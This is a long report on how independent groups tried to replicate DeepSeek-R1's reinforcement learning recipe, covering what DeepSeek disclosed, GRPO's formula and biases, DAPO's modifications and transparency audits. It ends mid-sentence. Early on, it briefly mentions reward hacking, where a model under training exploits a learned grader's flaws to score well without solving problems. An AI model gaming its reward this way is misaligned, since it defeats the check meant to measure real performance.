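# Independent replications of DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning recipe as a test of transparency

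## What DeepSeek published about R1 and what it kept back

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model that works through problems in mathematics, programming and science at length before answering. The Chinese company DeepSeek released it in January 2025 with open weights, so anyone can download and run it, and published a technical report on its training at the same time. DeepSeek did not release the training data or code. Within weeks, other research groups began trying to repeat the training from the report, and their results are a test of how complete and accurate the report was.

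### Base models, rule-based rewards and R1-Zero

The recipe starts with a base model, a language model that has learned only to predict text and has not yet been trained to follow instructions or to reason. Developers usually continue with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate worked examples. Reinforcement learning needs no such examples. The model writes its own answers, some procedure scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

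DeepSeek-AI's January report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes a rule-based reward, which scores answers with simple, fixed checks. For a mathematics problem, the model puts its final answer in a set format, such as a box, and a program compares it with the reference answer. For a programming problem, a program runs the model's code against test cases. A second reward goes to answers that keep the reasoning between a pair of tags. DeepSeek decided against using another neural network as the grader because a model under large-scale training tends to exploit the grader's flaws to get high scores without solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking.

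DeepSeek made R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without supervised fine-tuning first. This approach is now called zero RL. Over thousands of training steps, R1-Zero's pass@1 score on AIME 2024, a 30-question mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Pass@1 is the share of questions the model solves in one attempt, averaged over repeated attempts.

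The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model write a group of answers to each question and compares each answer's reward with the group average. It then makes above-average answers more likely and below-average answers less likely. The group average replaces the second, learned model that the older algorithm PPO needs to estimate expected reward.

### The four stages of R1

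R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. R1, the product model, was DeepSeek's remedy, and its training took four stages:

1. DeepSeek collected thousands of long worked solutions and fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base on them. This "cold start" gave the reinforcement learning a more stable and more readable place to begin.
2. The fine-tuned model went through the same reinforcement learning as R1-Zero, with one more reward for the proportion of words in the target language. DeepSeek accepted a slight loss of performance in exchange for legible text.
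3. DeepSeek had the resulting model answer many prompts several times over and kept only the correct answers, about 600,000 of them. It added about 200,000 samples of writing, factual questions, translation and the like, then went back to DeepSeek-V3-Base and fine-tuned it afresh on all 800,000.
4. A second round of reinforcement learning used rule-based rewards for mathematics, code and logic. For general requests it relied on learned reward models, which stood in for human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness.

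R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, compared with 79.2% for the December 2024 version of OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek also used the 800,000 samples for distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and released six smaller models made this way.

DeepSeek generated the 600,000 reasoning samples with the stage-two model, whose training began with the cold-start examples. A group without those examples therefore cannot recover DeepSeek's later data by following the published description. R1-Zero is much easier to replicate because its training had a single stage and used no worked solutions.

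Reproduction means repeating a result with the original code and data, while replication means repeating it from the published description with new code and data. DeepSeek released neither its training code nor its datasets, so outsiders could only replicate. Because the weights are open, anyone can also run R1 on a benchmark to check the reported score, but a correct score is compatible with almost any account of how the model was trained.

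### The January 2025 report

The first report described the method in detail but gave few numbers. DeepSeek published the GRPO formula, the prompt template, both kinds of reward and the order of the stages. It also gave the exact evaluation settings, including the sampling temperature and the maximum answer length of 32,768 tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one). The report described two failed approaches: rewarding individual steps of reasoning, and using the kind of tree search found in game-playing programs.

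One experiment in the report was especially useful to groups that could not train a 671-billion-parameter model, because it gave them a published score to aim for with a smaller one. DeepSeek ran zero RL on Qwen2.5-32B, an open base model from Alibaba about a twentieth the size of DeepSeek's own. The model reached 47.0% on AIME 2024 after more than 10,000 steps, while distillation from R1 brought the same base model to 72.6%.

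The method and results sections left out most of what a person needs to start such a run. They gave no learning rate, batch size or number of answers per question. DeepSeek did not state how many questions it had used for reinforcement learning or where it had found them, and it gave no values for the constants in the GRPO formula. For the cold start, it listed several ways of collecting examples that it had "explored", but gave no count for any of them. The sections also omitted hardware and cost.

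A competent group could use DeepSeek's account to build a broadly similar training run. If the results were disappointing, though, the group had no good way to tell whether the problem was in that account or in a setting the group had guessed.

### What the Nature publication added

On 17 September 2025 the journal *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version, with a long supplement. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the DeepSeek team responded to referees' comments by toning down its human-like descriptions of the model and by clarifying technical details, including the kinds of training data and the model's safety. In January 2026 DeepSeek also posted a revised version of its original report. The main changes between the first report and the later documents are these:

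| Item | January 2025 | From September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate, R1-Zero | Absent | 0.000003 |
| KL coefficient, R1-Zero | A letter without a value | 0.001 |
| Answers per question | Absent | 16 |
| Questions per step | Absent | 32 |
| Length of the R1-Zero run | "Thousands" of steps | 10,400 steps, or 1.6 epochs |
| Questions for reinforcement learning | Absent | 26,000 mathematics, 17,000 code, 22,000 science, 15,000 logic, 66,000 general |
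| Fine-tuning samples | About 800,000 | 804,745, with a breakdown by domain |
| Hardware and cost | Absent | 512 Nvidia H800 GPUs; $294,000 |
| Training datasets | Withheld | A sample only |
| Training code | Withheld | Withheld |

The learning rate sets how far each update moves the model's weights. The KL coefficient sets how strongly training penalizes the model for drifting from an earlier copy of itself. An epoch is one pass through the whole set of questions.

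The supplement to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1 Incentivizes Reasoning in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also contains the settings for the Qwen2.5-32B run, which are close to R1-Zero's except for a learning rate of 0.000002. In it, DeepSeek discloses that it had first tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. Neither made meaningful progress on AIME, and both began repeating themselves as their answers grew longer. DeepSeek saw large gains only at 32 billion parameters and above, and it now advises others to start with a big enough base model. The settings and the finding about small models would both have been very useful to other groups eight months earlier.

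Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who refereed the paper, explained in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that if every answer in a group is wrong, none earns a reward and the model has nothing to learn from. The method therefore needs a base model that already gets the answer right some of the time.

DeepSeek's account of the cold start changed most. It now explains that it sampled solutions from R1-Zero, kept those with correct answers and readable formatting, and used its DeepSeek-V3 model to polish them. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a conversational style, DeepSeek used a language model to rewrite much more in the same style, and people checked the output again. DeepSeek wanted reasoning in the first person because users find it more engaging. It concedes that R1's vivid style of thinking aloud "primarily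 reflect[s] DeepSeek-engineered heuristics", and that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should. Readers could not have inferred this from the January report, which mentioned post-processing by annotators in half a sentence.

DeepSeek also states in the supplement that the base model learned only from web pages and e-books. It did not deliberately add synthetic text, though some of the pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models. To keep test questions out of the training data, DeepSeek took its mathematics questions for reinforcement learning only from competitions held before 2023. It also deleted any text that shared a ten-token sequence with an evaluation question or solution, which removed about six million documents in mathematics alone. This filter would still miss a paraphrased test question, and DeepSeek grants that benchmarks from before 2024 may be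 contaminated for that reason.

The $294,000 estimate covers training R1-Zero and R1 and creating the fine-tuning data, assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. It excludes DeepSeek's preparatory experiments on a smaller model, which ran on different chips, and the cost of the base model, which Scientific American puts at roughly $6 million.

DeepSeek still keeps the training code private, along with all of the datasets except the sample. The supplement describes the training software module by module, but the code that DeepSeek lists as public is only for running the model.

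### Two checks on the late figures

Readers can check whether some of the new numbers agree with one another, as they should. The sums below are this report's own calculations.

DeepSeek reports that training R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 GPUs. That comes to 101,376 GPU-hours, in line with the 101,000 in the cost table. The agreement is only weak evidence that the figures are accurate, because DeepSeek very likely calculated its total the same way.

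The question counts are less consistent. At 32 questions per step, 10,400 steps use 332,800 questions, so if that was 1.6 epochs, the full set held 208,000 different questions. The supplement's table lists only 80,000 reasoning questions, or 88,000 with the 8,000 bug-fixing problems that the accompanying text seems to add. Including every general question about helpfulness and harmlessness brings the total to 166,000 at most, and R1-Zero's rule-based rewards could not have scored those questions anyway. With a set of 80,000, the same training would have taken about four epochs instead of 1.6.

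This may not be an error. The table covers reinforcement learning data in general, including material that only R1 used, so it may not describe R1-Zero's questions at all. In that case, readers have to infer how many questions R1-Zero was trained on, and DeepSeek has not disclosed what they were. A group that used the table to replicate R1-Zero could be working with well under half the original number of questions.

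### Outside audits

Researchers at Stanford and other universities regularly score AI developers on 100 items of disclosure in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. The December 2025 edition, Wan, Klyman and colleagues' *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, was the first to include DeepSeek. The project's summary page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), lists DeepSeek's score as 32 points, against a mean of 41 for the 13 companies. IBM scored highest with 95, and xAI and Midjourney tied for lowest with 14.

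OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did slightly better than DeepSeek as a group. Wan and colleagues place all three in the same middle band as DeepSeek, which contains seven companies and averages 36. The three that release open weights (DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba) average 30, so the other four (Anthropic, Google, Amazon and OpenAI) average about 40. Anthropic scored highest of those four and OpenAI lowest. OpenAI had lost 14 points since 2024, Google 6 and Anthropic 5, perhaps partly because the Index team had made several items stricter. Scores also depend on effort, since companies that write their own reports tend to score considerably higher. OpenAI and Google submitted their own, whereas the Index team compiled those for DeepSeek and Anthropic from public material.

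The scores on individual items in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* are a better guide than the total to whether outsiders could repeat R1's training, because about two thirds of the items deal with the released model and its use, including whistleblower policies. DeepSeek received zero on ten of the twelve items about acquiring data, which range from the names of public datasets to the pay of data workers. It earned the other two points for explaining its synthetic data. It also received zero on whether it described its data in enough detail for others to replicate. It earned every point on the stages of training, the objective of each stage, the amount of data, the hardware and the training time.

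*Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper Featured on the Cover of Nature?*, a critical review in the journal *Discover Artificial Intelligence*, makes a similar complaint. It says that the main article covers the training data in a single sentence, to the effect that it all came from the internet, and that the supplement counts the problems but leaves out where they came from, how DeepSeek collected them, and whether they contain bias or raise copyright concerns. The claim about origins is somewhat overstated, because DeepSeek names Codeforces and AtCoder as the source of 7,655 programming problems for the cold start, and it took the bug-fixing tasks from GitHub issues. Still, nobody could assemble the same dataset from types of source and a few site names. The review proposes mandatory, structured documentation for training data, which would close that gap.

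People close to the peer review were more positive. Kambhampati told Science News that DeepSeek had "basically showed its hand", so others could verify and improve on its methods. Lewis Tunstall, another referee, works at Hugging Face, the company behind the replication project Open-R1. He called the publication "a very welcome precedent" in Scientific American, and argued that without such openness it is very hard to judge whether these systems are risky. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, said that other firms should submit to the same process.

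The referees also raised the suspicion that DeepSeek had trained R1 on outputs from OpenAI's models, which no published setting could confirm or rule out. Media reports in January 2025 had suggested that people at OpenAI believed this. DeepSeek told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. Sun found the denial as convincing as one could expect in any publication. Tunstall said he could not be completely sure that R1 had not trained on OpenAI examples. But other labs' replication attempts had by then shown that pure reinforcement learning could reach very high performance, which persuaded him that DeepSeek had probably not needed them.

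## Attempts to repeat the training

Tunstall's confidence was based on other groups' results, which vary a good deal. Most of these groups copied R1-Zero, the simpler target, on base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

### Small models

The first well-known attempt was online by 24 January 2025, within days of R1's release. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) published *TinyZero*, code for a miniature version of R1-Zero built on Qwen2.5 models, with a training script for two GPUs. Their model learned Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines a handful of numbers to reach a target. A program can check the answer, so the puzzle suits a rule-based reward.

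The Independent's *DeepSeek AI replicated for just $30 using Countdown game* described TinyZero as a replication of R1 for under $30. Jiayi Pan, the Berkeley doctoral student who led the work, had claimed only to have reproduced R1-Zero "in the CountDown game". One kind of puzzle is a far easier test than competition mathematics. TinyZero is good evidence that a small group could build a working training loop from DeepSeek's description, but it has little bearing on whether DeepSeek's scores were achievable.

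*SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested the recipe much more broadly, running zero RL with GRPO on ten base models from the Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen families. Each model trained on about 8,000 problems from two public datasets, GSM8K (grade-school arithmetic) and MATH (competition problems graded from level 1 to level 5). A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and anything else earned 0. The training settings were nearly identical across models, though weaker models got easier problems and simpler prompts.

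Average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks rose for all ten models. Five of them are shown here, with AIME 2024 scores averaged over 32 attempts:

| Base model | Six-benchmark average, before and after | AIME 2024, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6 → 22.0 | 0.2 → 0.2 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 27.6 → 49.6 | 0.5 → 13.1 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 12.1 → 20.9 | 0.3 → 0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.3 → 55.2 | 0.3 → 15.6 |
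| Qwen2.5-32B | 45.9 → 61.9 | 4.5 → 27.2 |

The AIME results are less encouraging than the averages. Llama's GSM8K score rose from 39.7 to 79.2, but its AIME score did not change. Some of the gains on easier benchmarks may also come from the model learning to finish its answers properly, since base models often keep generating text until they hit the length limit.

The Qwen2.5-7B result qualifies DeepSeek's later warning about small base models. Some 7-billion-parameter models can make progress on AIME, depending on the choice of base model.

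Zeng and colleagues also found that several choices a replicator had to guess at in early 2025 could ruin a run:

- **Problem difficulty.** Mistral-7B got worse as the problems got harder, and on the hardest set its answers grew longer without becoming more accurate. Qwen2.5-7B showed the opposite pattern and did worst on the easiest set.
- **Format rewards.** Deducting a point whenever the final answer was not in a box made Llama-3.1-8B collapse, because the penalty also hit correct answers in the wrong format. Qwen2.5-7B coped at first and deteriorated later.
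- **Answers per question.** With one or four answers to each question, training Mistral-Small-24B was unstable. With 32, accuracy after 100 steps was about 6 points higher than with eight.

DeepSeek's format reward was a bonus, which is milder than the penalty in this experiment. The result therefore suggests that strict format rules can cause problems when training weak models, but it does not contradict DeepSeek's account of its 671-billion-parameter model.

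### The same base model at 32 billion parameters

The closest comparison with DeepSeek uses Qwen2.5-32B, the smaller model on which DeepSeek had published a score for zero RL. Three other groups trained the same base model. Zeng and colleagues' run is the last row of the table above. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, describes two runs, one with plain GRPO and one with a modified version also called DAPO. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses PPO instead.

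| Run on Qwen2.5-32B | Algorithm | Training questions | Answers per question | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | GRPO | Mathematics, code and science; number unpublished | 16 | 47.0 |
| *DAPO*, baseline | GRPO | 17,000 mathematics | 16 | 30 |
| *DAPO*, full version | Modified GRPO | 17,000 mathematics | 16 | 50 |
| Hu and colleagues | PPO | 129,000 mathematics and reasoning | 64 | 48.1 |
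| Zeng and colleagues | GRPO | About 8,000 mathematics | 8 | 27.2 |

Two outside groups matched DeepSeek's score, and both released their code and data. The two runs that followed the January report most literally scored 17 and 20 points lower than DeepSeek.

Compute differed as much as data did. Hu and colleagues advertise that they needed only a tenth of DeepSeek's training steps, which is true but misleading as a measure of efficiency, because each of their steps used 8,192 answers (64 for each of 128 questions) and each of DeepSeek's used 512. Their 1,200 steps used about 9.8 million answers in total, nearly twice the roughly 5.1 million in DeepSeek's 10,000 steps.

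*DAPO* makes the equivalent claim that it used half as many training steps as DeepSeek. This comparison is more reliable because the two groups' steps were the same size, but it still omits some computation. The DAPO method discards every question for which the model's answers are all right or all wrong and generates more answers to replace them, so the run produced more text than it trained on.

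Zeng and colleagues' run was probably far smaller than any of these. They also generated 8,192 answers per round, but their published curves for Mistral-Small-24B cover only about 100 rounds. If the Qwen run was similar, it used under a million answers. They cut off answers at 8,192 tokens during training, a quarter of DeepSeek's limit. The run scored 27.2, but under those conditions it is a weak test of DeepSeek's 47, which they did not set out to match.

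### How much of the difference is noise

Single-run scores on AIME 2024, where each question is worth 3.3 percentage points, would have made Zeng and colleagues' replication look much better than averaged scores did. Their 32B model scored 36.7% (11 questions) in a single run but 27.2% (about eight) when averaged over 32 runs. The score for their version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell further, from 40.0% to 24.0%.

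Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters 20 times each, changing only the random seed. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, they report that scores had a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points. The upper figure is probably a wider measure of spread, since a test of 30 independent questions cannot produce a standard deviation above about 9 points. Even so, a single run is close to useless for ranking similar models, and the researchers recommend averaging at least ten runs.

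Changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random each word choice is, also moved scores, by up to 15 points. Running the same model on a different computing cluster moved its AIME score by up to 8 points.

All the scores in the 32B comparison are averages, over 16 runs for Hu and colleagues, 32 for the other two outside groups and 64 for DeepSeek. With 32 runs, the sampling error is at most 1.6 points. The top three scores, 47.0, 48.1 and 50, are therefore best read as a rough tie, especially as the groups used different sampling settings. The plain GRPO run clearly fell short, since the ByteDance and Tsinghua team tested it in the same way as its other model, which scored 20 points higher.

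Averaging does not correct for overfitting to an old benchmark. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that many models trained with reinforcement learning did markedly worse on AIME 2025, and that small models already trained on R1's outputs gained little or nothing statistically significant from further reinforcement learning. They single out Open-Reasoner-Zero as a consistent exception that stayed competitive. Its 32B model scores 36.0 on AIME 2025, well below its 48.1 on AIME 2024 but far above the score of a base model without reinforcement learning. DeepSeek gave no AIME 2025 score for its own Qwen2.5-32B run, so nobody can compare the two on the newer questions.

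### Why plain GRPO fell short

The ByteDance and Tsinghua team blamed the January report, at least in part. *DAPO* reports that other groups had similar trouble and suggests that DeepSeek may have left out "critical training details". The team's own results support this reading. Its modified algorithm reached 50 with the same base model and only 17,000 questions, so neither the model nor a shortage of data kept the unmodified version from reaching that score.

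One plausible cause is the clip ratio, whose value DeepSeek disclosed later. In both GRPO and PPO, this ratio limits how far training can push the probability of any one token before the algorithm ignores further change. The usual value is 0.2, which lets a token become up to 1.2 times as likely as it was when the model wrote the answer. The expanded version of *DeepSeek-R1* lists a value of 10 for R1's first round of reinforcement learning, which lets a token become up to 11 times as likely. DeepSeek says the setting plays a "crucial role" and that a low value degrades performance. One of the fixes in DAPO was to raise the upper limit, though only to 0.28.

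A group that read the GRPO formula in January and filled in the standard value would thus have trained with a far tighter limit than DeepSeek did. DeepSeek does not list the clip ratio for its Qwen2.5-32B run, so this explanation for the gap is likely but unproven. It would also fit with the success of plain PPO. Hu and colleagues used the standard 0.2 but updated the model only once on each batch of answers. The limit only takes effect from the second update onwards, so their value hardly mattered.

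### Open-R1 and distillation

The most ambitious plan came from Hugging Face, which set out to rebuild the whole pipeline in public. Hugging Face's *Open R1* (2025) divides the work into three steps:

1. Replicate DeepSeek's small distilled models by collecting worked solutions from R1.
2. Replicate the pure reinforcement learning behind R1-Zero, which would probably require new large datasets for mathematics, reasoning and code.
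3. Go from a base model to a finished one through several stages of training, as DeepSeek did for R1.

Hugging Face has marked only the first step as complete, in an update of 26 May 2025. For this step, it released 350,000 checked solutions that R1 had written in mathematics, programming and science, and used them to train a 7-billion-parameter model. That model scored 52.7 on AIME 2024, compared with 51.3 for DeepSeek's equivalent. It was slightly ahead on science and programming questions and 4.5 points behind on MATH-500. The project also published code for GRPO training, with example settings for small models, but the repository lists no replication of R1-Zero.

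Hugging Face got nearly the same score with its own, smaller set of solutions, which confirms DeepSeek's distillation results quite well. But distillation starts from a finished R1 and would have worked equally well if DeepSeek had trained R1 in an entirely different way, so this result cannot be evidence about the reinforcement learning.

Hugging Face also ran DeepSeek's six distilled models to check their published scores. On AIME 2024, four scored lower than DeepSeek had reported and two scored higher. The largest gap was for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which scored 63.0 against DeepSeek's reported 70.0. Hugging Face considers its results consistent with DeepSeek's and attributes the small differences to the number of answers generated per question, because DeepSeek's January report gave a range of 4 to 64 without saying which number each benchmark used. This is a good explanation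 for differences of a point or two, but DeepSeek has since said that it used 64 for AIME, as Hugging Face had guessed. The seven-point gap therefore probably has another cause, such as the hardware and software effects that Hochlehnert and colleagues measured.

None of the runs described here comes close to R1's scale. The largest used a 32-billion-parameter base model, and none went through all four stages of R1's training. R1-Zero accounts for only $202,000 of DeepSeek's cost estimate, so price alone does not explain the gap, at least for large companies. A replicator would also need hundreds of high-end GPUs working together, suitable software, and enough money to cover the failed runs before a successful one.

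### What the disclosure contributed

OpenAI launched its reasoning model o1 in September 2024 without explaining how it was trained. *DAPO* groups the o1 announcement with the R1 report as documents that conceal key details. This seems too harsh on DeepSeek, because the DAPO team took its starting algorithm, type of reward and target score from DeepSeek's work, and had passed that target by 17 March 2025, two months after the R1 report.

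Perhaps the most valuable finding in DeepSeek's report was that such a simple recipe worked. Zeng and colleagues note that the standard practice until then was to fine-tune a model on worked examples before any reinforcement learning. They tested that practice on Mistral-Small-24B and found that it hurt performance. The base model reached an average of 49.6 after reinforcement learning, while a copy first fine-tuned for 4,000 steps reached only 34.0. DeepSeek's account of its failures with step-by-step rewards and tree search may have saved other groups from trying them.

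Most of the ingredients were already public, so it is hard to say how much of the credit belongs to DeepSeek's report. DeepSeek had published GRPO in 2024, and PPO dates from 2017. The Qwen2.5 models and the open training software that these groups used were available before R1. The report on Kimi k1.5, another reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning, came out in the same month as DeepSeek's. Hu and colleagues used a different algorithm from DeepSeek's, but they copied its prompt template almost word for word and compared their results with its scores.

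### Whether R1 learned from OpenAI's models

Some suspected that DeepSeek had distilled R1 from OpenAI's models, which DeepSeek denied. Tunstall argued that the replications suggest DeepSeek had no need to distill them.

DeepSeek ran its own experiment on this point, reported in the expanded *DeepSeek-R1*. It applied zero RL to Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released in August 2024, a month before o1, and so could not have learned from o1's reasoning. The trained model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for the ordinary instruction-following version of the same model. The test rules out o1 as a source, but not text from OpenAI's earlier models.

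That last possibility is also a problem for the outside replications. Every outside run that came near DeepSeek's score started from Qwen2.5, and Zeng and colleagues point out that its developers used a lot of synthetic text in pretraining. If some of that text contained worked reasoning from other companies' models, reinforcement learning may have drawn out a skill the base model had already learned by imitation. On Mistral-Small-24B, the strongest base model from another family in their study, the same recipe reached only 13.1 on AIME.

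Even a perfect replication from a base model with a fully known history would show only that DeepSeek's recipe is sufficient to produce a model like R1-Zero. DeepSeek could still have added something it did not mention, and ruling that out would require inspecting the data and training records it has kept private.

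## Controlled comparisons of the training algorithm, GRPO

DAPO's 20-point lead over plain GRPO on AIME 2024 shows that details of the algorithm can make a large difference. Several groups have tested such details by changing one part of the training at a time, and their results help show which parts of DeepSeek's recipe are necessary.

### The formula

For each question $q$, the model writes $G$ answers, $o_1$ to $o_G$, and a rule gives each answer a reward $r_i$. Training then adjusts the model to maximize this objective, given in *DeepSeek-R1*:

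$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\, D_{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{ref})\Big)\right]$$

$$\rho_i=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_i|q)}{\pi_{old}(o_i|q)}\qquad A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

- $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over questions and sampled answers.
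- $\pi_\theta(o_i|q)$ is the probability that the current model writes answer $o_i$, and $\pi_{old}(o_i|q)$ is the probability at the time the model actually wrote it. Their ratio, $\rho_i$, measures how much more or less likely the answer has become since then.
- $A_i$ is the advantage, which measures how much better the answer did than the rest of its group.
- $\varepsilon$ is the clip ratio, which limits how far training can push $\rho_i$.
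- $D_{KL}$ measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, $\pi_{ref}$, and $\beta$ is the KL coefficient.

DeepSeek used 16 answers per question for R1-Zero. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the advantages are:

| Correct answers out of 16 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | 0.0625 | 0.242 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
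| 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| 15 | 0.9375 | 0.242 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none |

When only one of the 16 answers to a question is correct, training pushes the model strongly toward it and weakly away from each of the other 15. When all 16 are correct or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the question provides no training signal.

### Two biases

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that two divisions in GRPO distort training. One is the division by the standard deviation. Without it, the advantages would be +0.94 and −0.06 for the question with one correct answer, and +0.5 and −0.5 for the evenly split one. The division scales up the first pair by a factor of about 4.1 and the second by a factor of 2, which roughly doubles the weight of the very hard question relative to the evenly split one. Very easy questions get the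 same boost.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, overstates this bias when it says that very easy and very hard questions get larger advantages than evenly split ones. Only the rare answer in the group gets a larger advantage. Ignoring signs, the 16 advantages add up to 7.7 for the question with one correct answer and 16 for the evenly split question, so the evenly split question still has the larger total effect.

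The other division is by the length of the answer. It does not appear in the R1 formula, but it does in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO. That version works token by token and averages over the tokens of each answer. If two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1, and one has 1,000 tokens while the other has 10,000, each token carries a penalty of 0.001 in the short answer and 0.0001 in the long one. Training therefore discourages each token of the long answer only a tenth as strongly, and wrong answers can grow longer over time. Among correct answers, training reinforces each token more strongly in the short ones.

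Liu and colleagues' correction, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO done right"), removes both divisions. The advantage is the reward minus the group's mean, and the loss is divided by a constant, such as the maximum answer length. When Liu and colleagues compared the two versions on Qwen2.5-1.5B, answers grew longer under both as the rewards rose, but under plain GRPO they kept growing after the rewards had leveled off. Dr. GRPO made wrong answers much shorter at similar accuracy. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model showed the same pattern after extra pretraining on mathematics. The correction therefore reduces the amount of text models generate, but the evidence that it makes them better at mathematics is weak.

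The same paper's headline result is 43.3% on AIME 2024, from a 7-billion-parameter model trained for 27 hours on eight GPUs. The recipe combined Dr. GRPO with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a prompt suited to that model and the harder MATH problems. The paper has no plain GRPO run with the same recipe, so the result doesn't show how much the correction contributed. The score equals 13 correct answers out of 30, which suggests a single evaluation run, and Zeng and colleagues' version of the same base model scored much lower when they averaged over many runs.

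Length averaging was also common in PPO code, although the PPO formula does not call for it. Liu and colleagues found it in all five open-source PPO implementations they checked, including Open-Reasoner-Zero's, and some of this code was older than GRPO. Outside groups could therefore have the bias whether they used GRPO or PPO.

### What DeepSeek said about averaging

The January report does not make clear whether R1's training averaged over tokens in this way. DeepSeek wrote the R1 formula for whole answers, as it had in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) a month earlier, and did not mention token averaging when explaining it. R1 probably used token averaging, because the formulas in both DeepSeekMath and *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek's report on a model from December 2025, average over each answer's tokens.

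DeepSeek also dropped the division by the standard deviation from the V3.2 formula, without comment. This is one of the two changes in Dr. GRPO, though DeepSeek may have arrived at it independently of Liu and colleagues.

### DAPO's four changes

The ByteDance and Tsinghua team made four changes to GRPO:

- **Long answers.** Plain GRPO punished any answer that the length limit cut off, even if the reasoning was sound. The team first ignored these answers, then added a penalty that grows gradually from 16,384 tokens to the limit of 20,480.
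- **Clipping.** The team raised the upper clip ratio from 0.2 to 0.28 and left the lower one at 0.2.
- **Token weighting.** Every token in a group counts equally, so long answers no longer get a discount.
- **Dynamic sampling.** The team replaced questions whose answers were all right or all wrong. As the model improves, it gets more questions entirely right, and without replacements fewer and fewer questions in each batch provide a signal.

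*DAPO* gives the AIME 2024 score after each addition:

| Version | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 | |
| Ignore cut-off answers | 36 | 6 |
| Raise the upper clip ratio | 38 | 2 |
| Add the gradual length penalty | 41 | 3 |
| Weight all tokens equally | 42 | 1 |
| Add dynamic sampling | 50 | 8 |

Dynamic sampling and ignoring cut-off answers account for 14 of the 20 points. The gains of one and two points are within the sampling error. Because the team added each change on top of the earlier ones, the gains might also differ if the changes were added in another order. Equal token weighting may be more useful than its one-point gain implies, since the team says that it made training more stable and controlled answer length better.

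### The clip ratio

The team raised the upper limit because its early runs lost variety. The model soon wrote nearly identical answers to some questions, which left it little to learn from. *DAPO* traces this to the way the limit works. Since it is a multiple of the starting probability, it barely restricts common tokens but holds rare ones down, including those that might begin a new line of reasoning. The table gives the highest probability a token can reach before training stops rewarding further increases:

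| Starting probability | Clip ratio 0.2 | Clip ratio 0.28 | Clip ratio 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.012 | 0.0128 | 0.11 |
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.064 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.64 | No limit |

DAPO's change is small compared with the clip ratio of 10 that DeepSeek used for R1. DAPO kept its lower clip ratio at 0.2 because, its developers say, a larger one would drive some tokens' probabilities to zero. In DeepSeek's formula, a ratio of 10 puts the lower limit at −9, which has no effect because a ratio of probabilities can't be negative. If DeepSeek applied the formula as written, it trained R1 without the lower limit that DAPO's developers thought necessary.

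It is not entirely clear from the R1 formula whether the value of 10 applied to whole answers or to individual tokens. Read literally, the formula limits how much the probability of a whole answer can increase. For an answer of 5,000 tokens, an elevenfold increase averages only 0.05% per token, which is a tight limit. DeepSeek's formulas before and after R1 make the token-by-token reading more likely, but a group trying to copy the setting would have to choose between two very different limits.

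DeepSeek's earlier work did not show that the clipping limit mattered. DeepSeekMath updated the model only once after each round of answers, so the limit never took effect. DAPO made 16 updates per round, so the limit could take effect.

DeepSeek first called the clip ratio crucial in its later account, at least six months after DAPO's developers had published their own solution. DeepSeek evidently considered the setting an important discovery, because the contributions section of the expanded *DeepSeek-R1* credits one researcher with proposing a large clipping range and three with demonstrating its significance. Its omission from the January report was therefore serious. It is less clear how much of the gap between plain GRPO and DeepSeek's run the clip ratio explains. DAPO's modest increase added only two points, and neither group has published a comparison of DAPO's 0.28 with DeepSeek's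 10.

### GRPO against PPO

GRPO is probably not essential to the recipe, since Hu and colleagues matched DeepSeek's 32B score with PPO. Their result depended on the PPO parameter λ (lambda).

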